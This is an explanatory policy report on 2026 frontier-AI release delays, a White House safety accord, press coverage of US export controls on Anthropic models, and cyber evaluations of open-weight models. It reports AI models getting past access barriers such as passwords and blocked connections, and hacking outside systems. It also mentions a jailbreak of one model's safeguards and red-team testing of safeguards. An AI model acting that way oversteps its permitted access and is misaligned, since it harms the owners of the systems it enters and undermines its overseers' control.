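On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

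Much of an AI agent's usefulness comes from its persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle needs constant supervision. But some obstacles, such as passwords and blocked connections, are deliberate, and a model that keeps trying may treat them as more problems to solve. This is roughly what went wrong in the summer's tests.

OpenAI held back a public release, as it had with GPT-5.6 in June, but this time it cited a fault in the model. The announcement came at a convenient time, a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, but OpenAI may not have chosen the timing, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

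The company was also under pressure over its record. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a change in how the company treated its researchers' warnings. Relying on such decisions would still be risky, because the same executives could have overruled the researchers again.

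### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its delay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

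1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
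3. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that some of these measures will later become law but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

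None of the four layers sets a release date or requires a waiting period or government review before launch. The accord could still slow a release if an auditor found a fault and the board committee insisted on fixing it first, but that decision would belong to the company's directors. Under the executive order of 2 June, by contrast, officials can examine a model themselves if the developer agrees.

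The signatories and the administration interpreted the accord differently. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote on X that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would develop "robust internal controls". Amodei and Sacks could both support the text because it neither requires nor rules out legislation.

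Members of Congress had no formal part in the accord, though the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, joined Trump and the executives when they met the press. *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) reported that some politicians mocked the document for calling Trump president of the "Unites States". The more substantial complaint was that the companies would assess their own work. The outside audit partly addresses this, but companies that police themselves also decide what to do with an auditor's findings.

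The industry's political ties gave critics another reason for doubt. AI executives and investors made some of the largest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the committee $25 million. At the signing of the pact, Trump also renewed his support for building data centres quickly, despite local opposition over electricity demand and costs.

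On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He asked Congress to write the new name into law, but left the technology's safety to a voluntary agreement.

### What the companies told investors

Both leading developers were seeking large sums from investors while warning about their products. Basu reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman would delay the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

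In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company went ahead with its listing in November. Companies routinely list dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of caution. Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed a delay that would cost it money, which is better evidence.

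### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's November statements

When he presented the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced the force on Sunday 4 October. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026) described it as a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

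A president can use a task force to coordinate powers that agencies already have, including the export controls that Commerce used in June. Only Congress can create a new power to license models or block their release. The Force could therefore change who in the government makes such decisions, but Congress would still have to pass the law Amodei wanted.

Trump's language softened in November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

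The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means measures that companies adopt voluntarily or that officials arrange case by case. The accord and the June request to OpenAI both fit that description. The directive against Anthropic was binding, but it was an order to one company under an existing law. Trump's administration had shown that it would compel a company in a particular case, but in the autumn Trump opposed general rules, which would have limited the companies and given officials less freedom to improvise.

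### What Anthropic delayed on 30 November

Accounts of Anthropic's six-week delay differ on what the company postponed. Johnson reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, before further training and testing. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that the start of pretraining moved from November to January.

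The six-week delay therefore applies to training. Starting later will probably push back the public release too, but possibly by less than six weeks, because Anthropic could make up some of the time.

The confusion is understandable, because Amodei described separate delays in the same essay. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. This pushed back some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

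| Company | What it held back | Stated reason | Effect on public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported in August | Training, for two weeks | Hack involving Hugging Face | Indirect at most |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Direct |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to secure the model and improve its alignment | Probably later, by an unknown amount |
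| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Classifiers below the required standard | Direct |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | Full use of a frontier model by its own staff | More testing and stronger monitoring | None stated |

According to Lotz, Amodei said Anthropic postponed the pretraining mainly to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. He said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

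Outsiders can see when a launch is late, but they can hardly check when a company had planned to start training. Evaluators inside the company could help check this. Anthropic has brought in staff from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait restricts Anthropic's internal use of the model and does not set a public release date.

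The safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced by the strategy behind these measures. Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks that getting rivals to match those standards does not justify encouraging them to race. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it will give up some of its lead, but this does not settle the argument, because the strategy works only if other companies follow.

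### Whether the government asked for any of these delays

OpenAI cited its researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral. Neither explanation suggests a government request like the one OpenAI received in June.

That does not rule out private pressure. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had kept the terms of its August testing framework secret, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Outsiders who do not know when officials can ask for more time cannot tell whether they have done so. The executives also knew that Commerce had forced a model off the market in June, which gave them a reason to fix problems before officials found them.

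### Amodei's proposal for government-ordered pauses

In the November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. According to Johnson, Amodei considered letting the government control the pace by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, or by stopping them from training and deploying new models until they had developed matching safeguards.

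Amodei is open to both pauses and limits on computing power. He prefers pauses because they would give a company that wants to move on a reason to develop better safety measures, whereas a limit on computing power would slow companies regardless of how careful they are. He suggested that Congress could authorise the renamed CAISI to decide when a pause is warranted.

This would turn a testing office that companies deal with voluntarily into one that could stop their work. The office would also have to make a difficult judgement, because testers can't examine a model before it is trained and would have to estimate its abilities from earlier models and the developer's plans.

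Amodei wants the federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, leaving states free to set stricter rules in most areas. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei's positions partly counter the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself, since a company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for one national rule and immunity for following it.

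The proposal came as power in Congress was about to change hands. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and Democrats won a majority in November. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

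## How the press reported and judged the interventions

Anyone could read Amodei's November proposal, but journalists had much less information about the government's actions in June. The government kept its order against Anthropic secret, and the public learned of its request to OpenAI from a leak. Reporters relied on unnamed sources for missing details, and several columnists passed judgment before anyone outside the dispute had read the order.

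### How the news came out

Anthropic announced its own shutdown on Friday 12 June. The government had not disclosed the order, as Just Security noted, so early coverage relied on the company's description of it. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. The text matched Anthropic's account of the order's scope and its lack of stated reasons.

David Sacks gave the government's side on X under his own name, while other officials spoke anonymously. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, drew on two administration officials and a senior White House official, who described a frantic day of trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported a senior official's complaint that the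 company had handled the vulnerabilities recklessly and damaged the government's trust.

These officials worked for the same administration and all had reason to present the order as a last resort, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Anthropic's unnamed sources had the opposite interest. Politico also reported, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, that Andy Jassy raised the jailbreak while Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If that is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model. *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, was about the competing accounts themselves.

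Some details changed as columnists repeated them. Rehmat (2026) wrote in *The moral of the Fable*, a column in Qatar's Gulf Times, that the Commerce Department had given Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. That deadline came from the telephone call, not the order.

The news about GPT-5.6 first came from inside OpenAI, through The Information, which learned from two people what Sam Altman had told staff at a question-and-answer session and then obtained the wording of a memo. The memo was better evidence than an anonymous briefing because readers knew who had written it and for whom. Other outlets repeated the story, and on 26 June OpenAI published an announcement, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described as confirming media leaks. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Altman also posted publicly that the limited preview was "bad news"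 and had replaced the open launch OpenAI was planning. This suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone that day, so the request probably delayed public access by most or all of the 13 days.

Reporters also went back to the same few critics. Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, appears in Axios, in two Fortune articles and at length in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Fortune twice used the same remark from Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. Readers of all this coverage might have overestimated the number of critics. In early July SmarterX, an AI education company, wrote that Ball was about to join OpenAI. The move hardly explains his attacks on an order that hurt OpenAI's main rival, but it is relevant to any later comments he made on how the government treats AI companies.

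Government officials were among the main sources for the June 2026 coverage, although many would not give their names. Earlier research suggests that this was unusual for reporting on AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. The comparison is limited because the study covered only British outlets and was published eight years before the 2026 events.

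### Testing "first" and "approved"

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web, reported that Washington had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, and Axios reported the same. The White House had objected in April to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, but some customers already had the model by then.

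An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing the latest models", a remark that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeated. It is unclear whether officials asked before or after Fable 5 came out on 9 June. If they asked before, the request to OpenAI was the second of its kind. Mowshowitz considered both possibilities and thought the official probably meant a request after Amazon's warning. Politico's account supports this, because its sources described an effort to pull a model that was already public. An Anthropic source had also told Axios that officials did not object to the launch date.

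The claim is therefore probably true if it means that this was the first publicly known request to an American company to limit a model before launch. Outsiders can't rule out an earlier informal request, which may have left no public record. Broader versions of the claim are wrong because the government had already tried to influence who got a model. Roytburg and Nolan were more careful, writing that it was the second time in a month that a leading company had held back its best model over its capabilities.

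The word "approved" is harder to judge. Roytburg and Nolan's headline referred to "Trump-approved customers", although nothing in their article suggests that Trump looked at a list. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that OpenAI would start with partners the government had approved.

Altman's memo to staff supports that word, but OpenAI's milder public announcement does not. No public record shows that officials turned a customer down, so it would be safer to write that OpenAI let officials vet its first customers. The Center for American Progress went further, arguing that the "green light" in July was "formalizing the practice of government approval" for releases. "Formalizing" is the wrong word, however, because the government had issued no rule or written decision.

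### What the story was about

Journalists and columnists framed the June events in five main ways, each suggesting a different culprit. They often mixed these framings in one article.

Some commentators treated the order as a security precaution. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, accepted that the new models were better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that Anthropic had been right to release them cautiously. It argued that people can break the guardrails on a publicly released model, and that somebody apparently had. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos had made this argument easier to make. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), in Jeremy Kahn's Fortune newsletter Eye on AI, reported that others who believed those warnings also thought the company might have been reckless to release Fable 5.

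Other writers thought the government was running a licensing system without admitting it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote that companies now needed permission to release a frontier model. In Eye on AI, Kahn called the regime mandatory but "ad hoc and opaque", and quoted Ball's complaint that the requirements were always secret, "even to the administration itself". Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported similar criticism from researchers, including Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

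The word "mandatory" was premature on 17 June, when Commerce had acted against only one company. It became more plausible the following week, with the request to OpenAI. Criticism continued after the controls on Fable 5 were lifted. Fortune (2026) wrote on 2 July that the country still had "essentially a licensing regime", and on 13 October Conner (2026) still used the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, a national security law publication. The administration had not yet published its August framework, and Conner asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

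Both critics and supporters of the government cited the race with China. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The journalist Derek Thompson, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the administration was inconsistent in treating AI as ordinary enough to sell advanced chips to China but too dangerous for the British employees of New York banks. On the conservative site Townhall, Sheehan (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Actions Speak Much Louder Than Words* that the company's conduct challenged US policy just as Chinese competition was growing.

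Axios also reported that Chinese models were climbing the usage rankings at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It attributed the rise to customers trying to cut costs, so the rankings are not evidence that the shutdown drove anyone to Chinese models.

Investors mainly saw the interventions as a threat to AI companies' valuations. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that they were "hugely bearish", because markets would value a company less if the government could delay its best products. The Spectator Australia's *Is the White House trying to hurt Anthropic?* (2026) said the weekend's events looked more like an attack on Anthropic's valuation before its stock market listing than a publicity stunt to raise it. Kahn noted that some people saw an opportunity for start-ups selling narrow tools to particular professions, because export rules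 were less likely to affect them.

The worst fears about Anthropic's value now look exaggerated. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* put the company's value at $965 billion in June. Anthropic's later prospectus described how it could reach more than twice that, and the listing went ahead in November.

The simplest explanation was the feud between Anthropic and the administration. Combs (2026) raised this suspicion in the headline of an article for the Emirati newspaper The National, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, and Fortune (2026) reported on the first day that some insiders shared it. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. But Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reproduced a 13 June post in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out and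 claimed that every passing day proved it right.

Hegseth's post shows hostility but not why Commerce acted, and other evidence suggests the order was not simply a vendetta. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported that Trump said a week after the order that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly". Officials then asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to restrict a comparable model. Personal dislike may explain why Anthropic got such a harsh order, but not why the government intervened in both releases.

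### What editorials and columns concluded

The Washington Post's editorial board was among the order's harshest critics. Its editorial *How not to defend against cyberthreats* (2026) argued that rival models were nearly as good at finding flaws, so the government had taken a tool from defenders without removing the threat. It also accused the administration of abandoning the restraint it had promised in an executive order ten days earlier. It partly blamed Anthropic for hyping its models and then "acting surprised" when officials believed it. The board favored countering dangerous AI with more AI "in the right hands".

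The paper disclosed a conflict of interest. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning had prompted the order. The editorial board was unlikely to be doing him a favour, because the editorial went against Amazon's apparent interest in having its warning taken seriously.

The Wall Street Journal's conservative editorial board had already attacked the administration in February for its treatment of Anthropic over the Pentagon contract. The board approved of the company's models but thought the government was turning a modest dispute into a "self-destructive show of brute political force", according to AlterNet's *'China wins'*. Raw Story, another left-wing site, covered the editorial in *'Needless display of brute punishment'*, and both sites were plainly pleased to find a conservative newspaper attacking Trump. The editorial appeared more than three months before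 Fable 5, so it is evidence of the board's view of the feud but not of the June order.

The Economist's *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) noted that Amodei had called for binding regulation two days before the shutdown and got something quite different from what he meant. Reason, a libertarian magazine, gave prominence to Katie Moussouris's criticism of the order. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, thought that Anthropic had invited trouble by raising "the regulatory temperature in Washington" but still called the order outrageous. He thus separated the question of whether Anthropic deserved sympathy from the question of whether the government had acted well, which many commentators conflated. Mowshowitz praised Thierer's position.

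Conservative columnists focused more on whether Anthropic had brought the restrictions on itself. *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (Decker, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, blamed the restrictions on the company's lobbying for regulation and export controls, but also criticised Commerce's measures as heavy-handed. Some technologists also blamed Anthropic. According to Kahn, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses warnings that it could end humanity, endorsed the view that the company was responsible for its own situation. Mowshowitz replied that asking for some regulation did not amount to asking for measures this destructive.

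Socialist writers objected to both the government and Anthropic. In *US government forces shutdown of Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, published on the World Socialist Web Site, Blake (2026) saw a "growing fusion of the capitalist state with the technology monopolies" and a drive to use AI for war. This interpretation does not fit easily with an order that took a company's best product off the market, but it fits the Pentagon contracts better.

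After the White House accord in September, critics on the left complained that the government was doing too little. Aronoff (2026) wrote in the New Republic article *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* that Trump and the technology executives shared a "sense of total impunity". On the conservative site RedState, Clark (2026) presented the new task force as a body that would lead America's AI efforts, in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*. The administration had forced one company's models offline in June and left six companies to police themselves in September. A critic could consistently object to both decisions, because neither set a rule that the public could hold anyone to.

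### How other countries reacted

Users abroad lost access to Anthropic's best models because of a decision their governments had no part in. *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer*, in Britain's Spectator, described a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin, all cut off at once as if they were equally dangerous. British citizens got no exemption, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Economist described America's closest allies as "shellshocked".

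Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never a good idea to have only one option. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen wanted Europe to avoid "risky dependencies" on any single supplier or country. The European Union had launched its plan for technological independence, with more data centres and chip production, before Commerce acted, so the shutdown gave European officials an example to cite for an existing policy.

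A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, answered that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected allies too. Commentators doubted that this would reassure allies. The Reuters commentary called the affair a possible cautionary tale about depending on the United States. A column in the Australian newspaper The Age, *Trump's war on Anthropic threatens America's dominance of AI* (2026), called the order heavy-handed and the administration's policy even less coherent than before. Later in the month, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that criticism was mounting as the White House extended its limits to a second company. Germany's public broadcaster was less sure whom to blame. Its article *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use* (Howard, 2026) asked a security researcher whether the concerns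 were real or a publicity stunt had backfired.

The order also undercut the administration's own trade policy, which encouraged other countries to build on American AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball argued that officials had shown they no longer cared about the export programme by so abruptly withdrawing the best models from all foreign use. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry expected other countries' growing wish for their own AI to hinder the programme and called for a more coherent and transparent policy.

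Building a national model, the most obvious protection against another such order, is expensive and may not help much. Commerce left Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, so, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a European model would have been useful only if it was substantially better. Mowshowitz thought Europe could realistically do little except negotiate for access and build some leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw one consolation in the administration's choice of restriction, which he thought was so clumsy that it would probably collapse, and it did within three weeks.

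Open-weight models offer cheaper protection against a shutdown. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Kahn reported delight among China's open-source developers and panic in Europe. Leicht told Axios that these models would make an attractive back-up for some uses, with relatively little risk. A back-up would keep a business running during a shutdown, but the business would still want the American model back. Leicht also thought that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres and chips to make the administration reconsider.

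### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

The research firm Gartner, quoted by Axios, called the June order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, but Italy had done much the same three years earlier. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. Blake's article made a narrower claim that the Italian case does not contradict, which was that the June order was the first shutdown the US government had imposed on a deployed AI model.

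In both cases the company withdrew a service because it could not otherwise obey an order about certain users. The Garante's order concerned people in Italy, so OpenAI could withdraw its service in that country alone. Anthropic would have had to identify foreigners everywhere, including in the United States, so it shut out everybody.

The Garante also published its reasons. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. It cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details. In April it published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make, with deadlines. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The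 block lasted about four weeks, longer than the 18 days of controls on Fable 5, but for much of that time OpenAI and its customers knew what changes would end it.

Italians who disliked the block could also complain to their own regulator and elected politicians. The company in Berlin had no such recourse in 2026, because only the US Commerce Department could grant the licence or withdraw the order.

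## Whether holding back a release makes people safer

The June restrictions took useful models away from people who had done nothing wrong, and officials justified this on security grounds. That justification holds only if attackers lacked an equally good tool and defenders could use the extra time.

### How a head start works

Anthropic limited its April release to give defenders a head start, so that attackers who later got a similar model would have fewer flaws to exploit. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the gap between the best closed and open models as "preparation time". In July AISI put that gap at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

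Simple arithmetic can help show when a delay is useful. Suppose a developer gives a new model to defenders immediately but delays the public release by D weeks. Rivals match the model after N months, and patching takes M months. Suppose attackers can bypass the public version's safeguards, so they gain the model's capabilities at the earlier of its public launch and the rival model's appearance. People are then exposed until patching is finished. The delay shortens their exposure by D weeks, N months or M months, whichever is shortest.

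In the table below, N is five months (about 22 weeks), which is within AISI's range. M covers finding a flaw, writing the fix and getting every user to install it. It has no standard value for that reason, so the table uses two values, three months (13 weeks) and nine months (39 weeks).

| Patching takes (M) | Public release delayed by (D) | Weeks exposed without the delay | Weeks exposed with it |
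|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 13 | 11 |
| 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 | 0 |
| 13 weeks | 20 weeks | 13 | 0 |
| 39 weeks | 22 weeks | 39 | 17 |
| 39 weeks | 30 weeks | 39 | 17 |

If patching takes three months, a delay like the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release removes about two of the 13 weeks of exposure. Longer delays remove more, but delaying beyond 13 weeks adds no protection. If patching takes nine months, rivals catch up before defenders finish, and one company's delay cannot remove the last 17 weeks of exposure.

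This assumes that defenders have the model during the wait. Commerce's directive of 12 June took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's partners too. If defenders are shut out, they start and finish D weeks late, so a short delay moves the 13 weeks of exposure later without shortening them. A delay longer than N lengthens the exposure, because the rival model reaches attackers while defenders are still waiting.

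The benefit also shrinks if the public version's safeguards work, since attackers then gain little on launch day, whenever it comes. And M is longest for the organisations least able to withstand it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a warning from an opponent of open-sourcing dangerous abilities that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn how to attack anyone who has not installed it.

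### Testing safeguards and undoing mistakes

A delay gives testers time to attack a model's safeguards before the public can. OpenAI had used 700,000 GPU hours trying to break GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

Holding back a release makes people safer only if testers find what attackers would find. Fable 5 counts against this, since Amazon found a jailbreak within two days of its launch. Anthropic could probably have trained its new classifier while the model was still on sale, so the shutdown's main benefit was 18 days of protection against a technique that, according to the company's evidence, gave attackers very little.

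The release of an open-weight model is also hard to undo. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. A closed model is much easier to withdraw. Anthropic switched off two of them within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

Still, after a closed model is withdrawn, attackers know about any flaws they have already found, and rivals have any answers they have already collected. Rivals can use those answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, releasing a model early shortens N, and holding it back gains more time than calculated above.

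### The claim that China had already caught up

If attackers could already download an equally good model in June, N was zero and the delays gained no time. In late June Axios reported that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. OODA Loop ran the headline *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, but the summary beneath it limited the match to "some cybersecurity scenarios".

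Both evaluations tested GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai published on 16 June, four days after Anthropic's shutdown. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) identified the evaluators as the companies Semgrep and Graphistry.

Semgrep tested whether models could find one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a logged-in user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in the request. The models searched real open-source applications in which Semgrep already knew of such flaws. Semgrep scored them using F1, which combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of the known flaws it finds. A model that raised no false alarms but found only a quarter of the flaws would score 40%.

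*We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% in Semgrep's tests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. GPT-5.5's score rose to 61% when Semgrep ran it inside its own software, which first points the model to the relevant parts of a program. The software around a model (its "harness") therefore affected scores far more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude did. Despite the title, Semgrep did not test Mythos.

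The company also warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run", and a later run justified the warning. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.2 fell to 26.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%. The Chinese model still led, but by much less than its own score had changed between runs.

Graphistry tested models on 59 security investigation tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 28, tying with some setups built on proprietary models, while Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own harness. *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (eWeek, 2026) reported these figures and concluded that the two evaluations supported a narrow claim about assisted security analysis. They did not show that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at writing attacks or finding unknown flaws by itself.

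Tencent (2026) offered better evidence that the models performed about equally well. It reported that its own harness raised an older open model, GLM-5.1, from 68.7% to 84.0% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Tencent ran the test itself, and it lowered its first result from 85.1% after finding rule violations in part of the run. Even so, an attacker with a good harness had little need for Mythos 5 on this task.

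### What official evaluators found

American models were well ahead at turning known flaws into working attacks, which is harder than reproducing the flaws. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported results on ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix for each, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Across several tests, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

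AISI reached much the same result on 70 short tasks. It also ran longer tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. On one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, similarly found that the model showed good technical skill on short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios.

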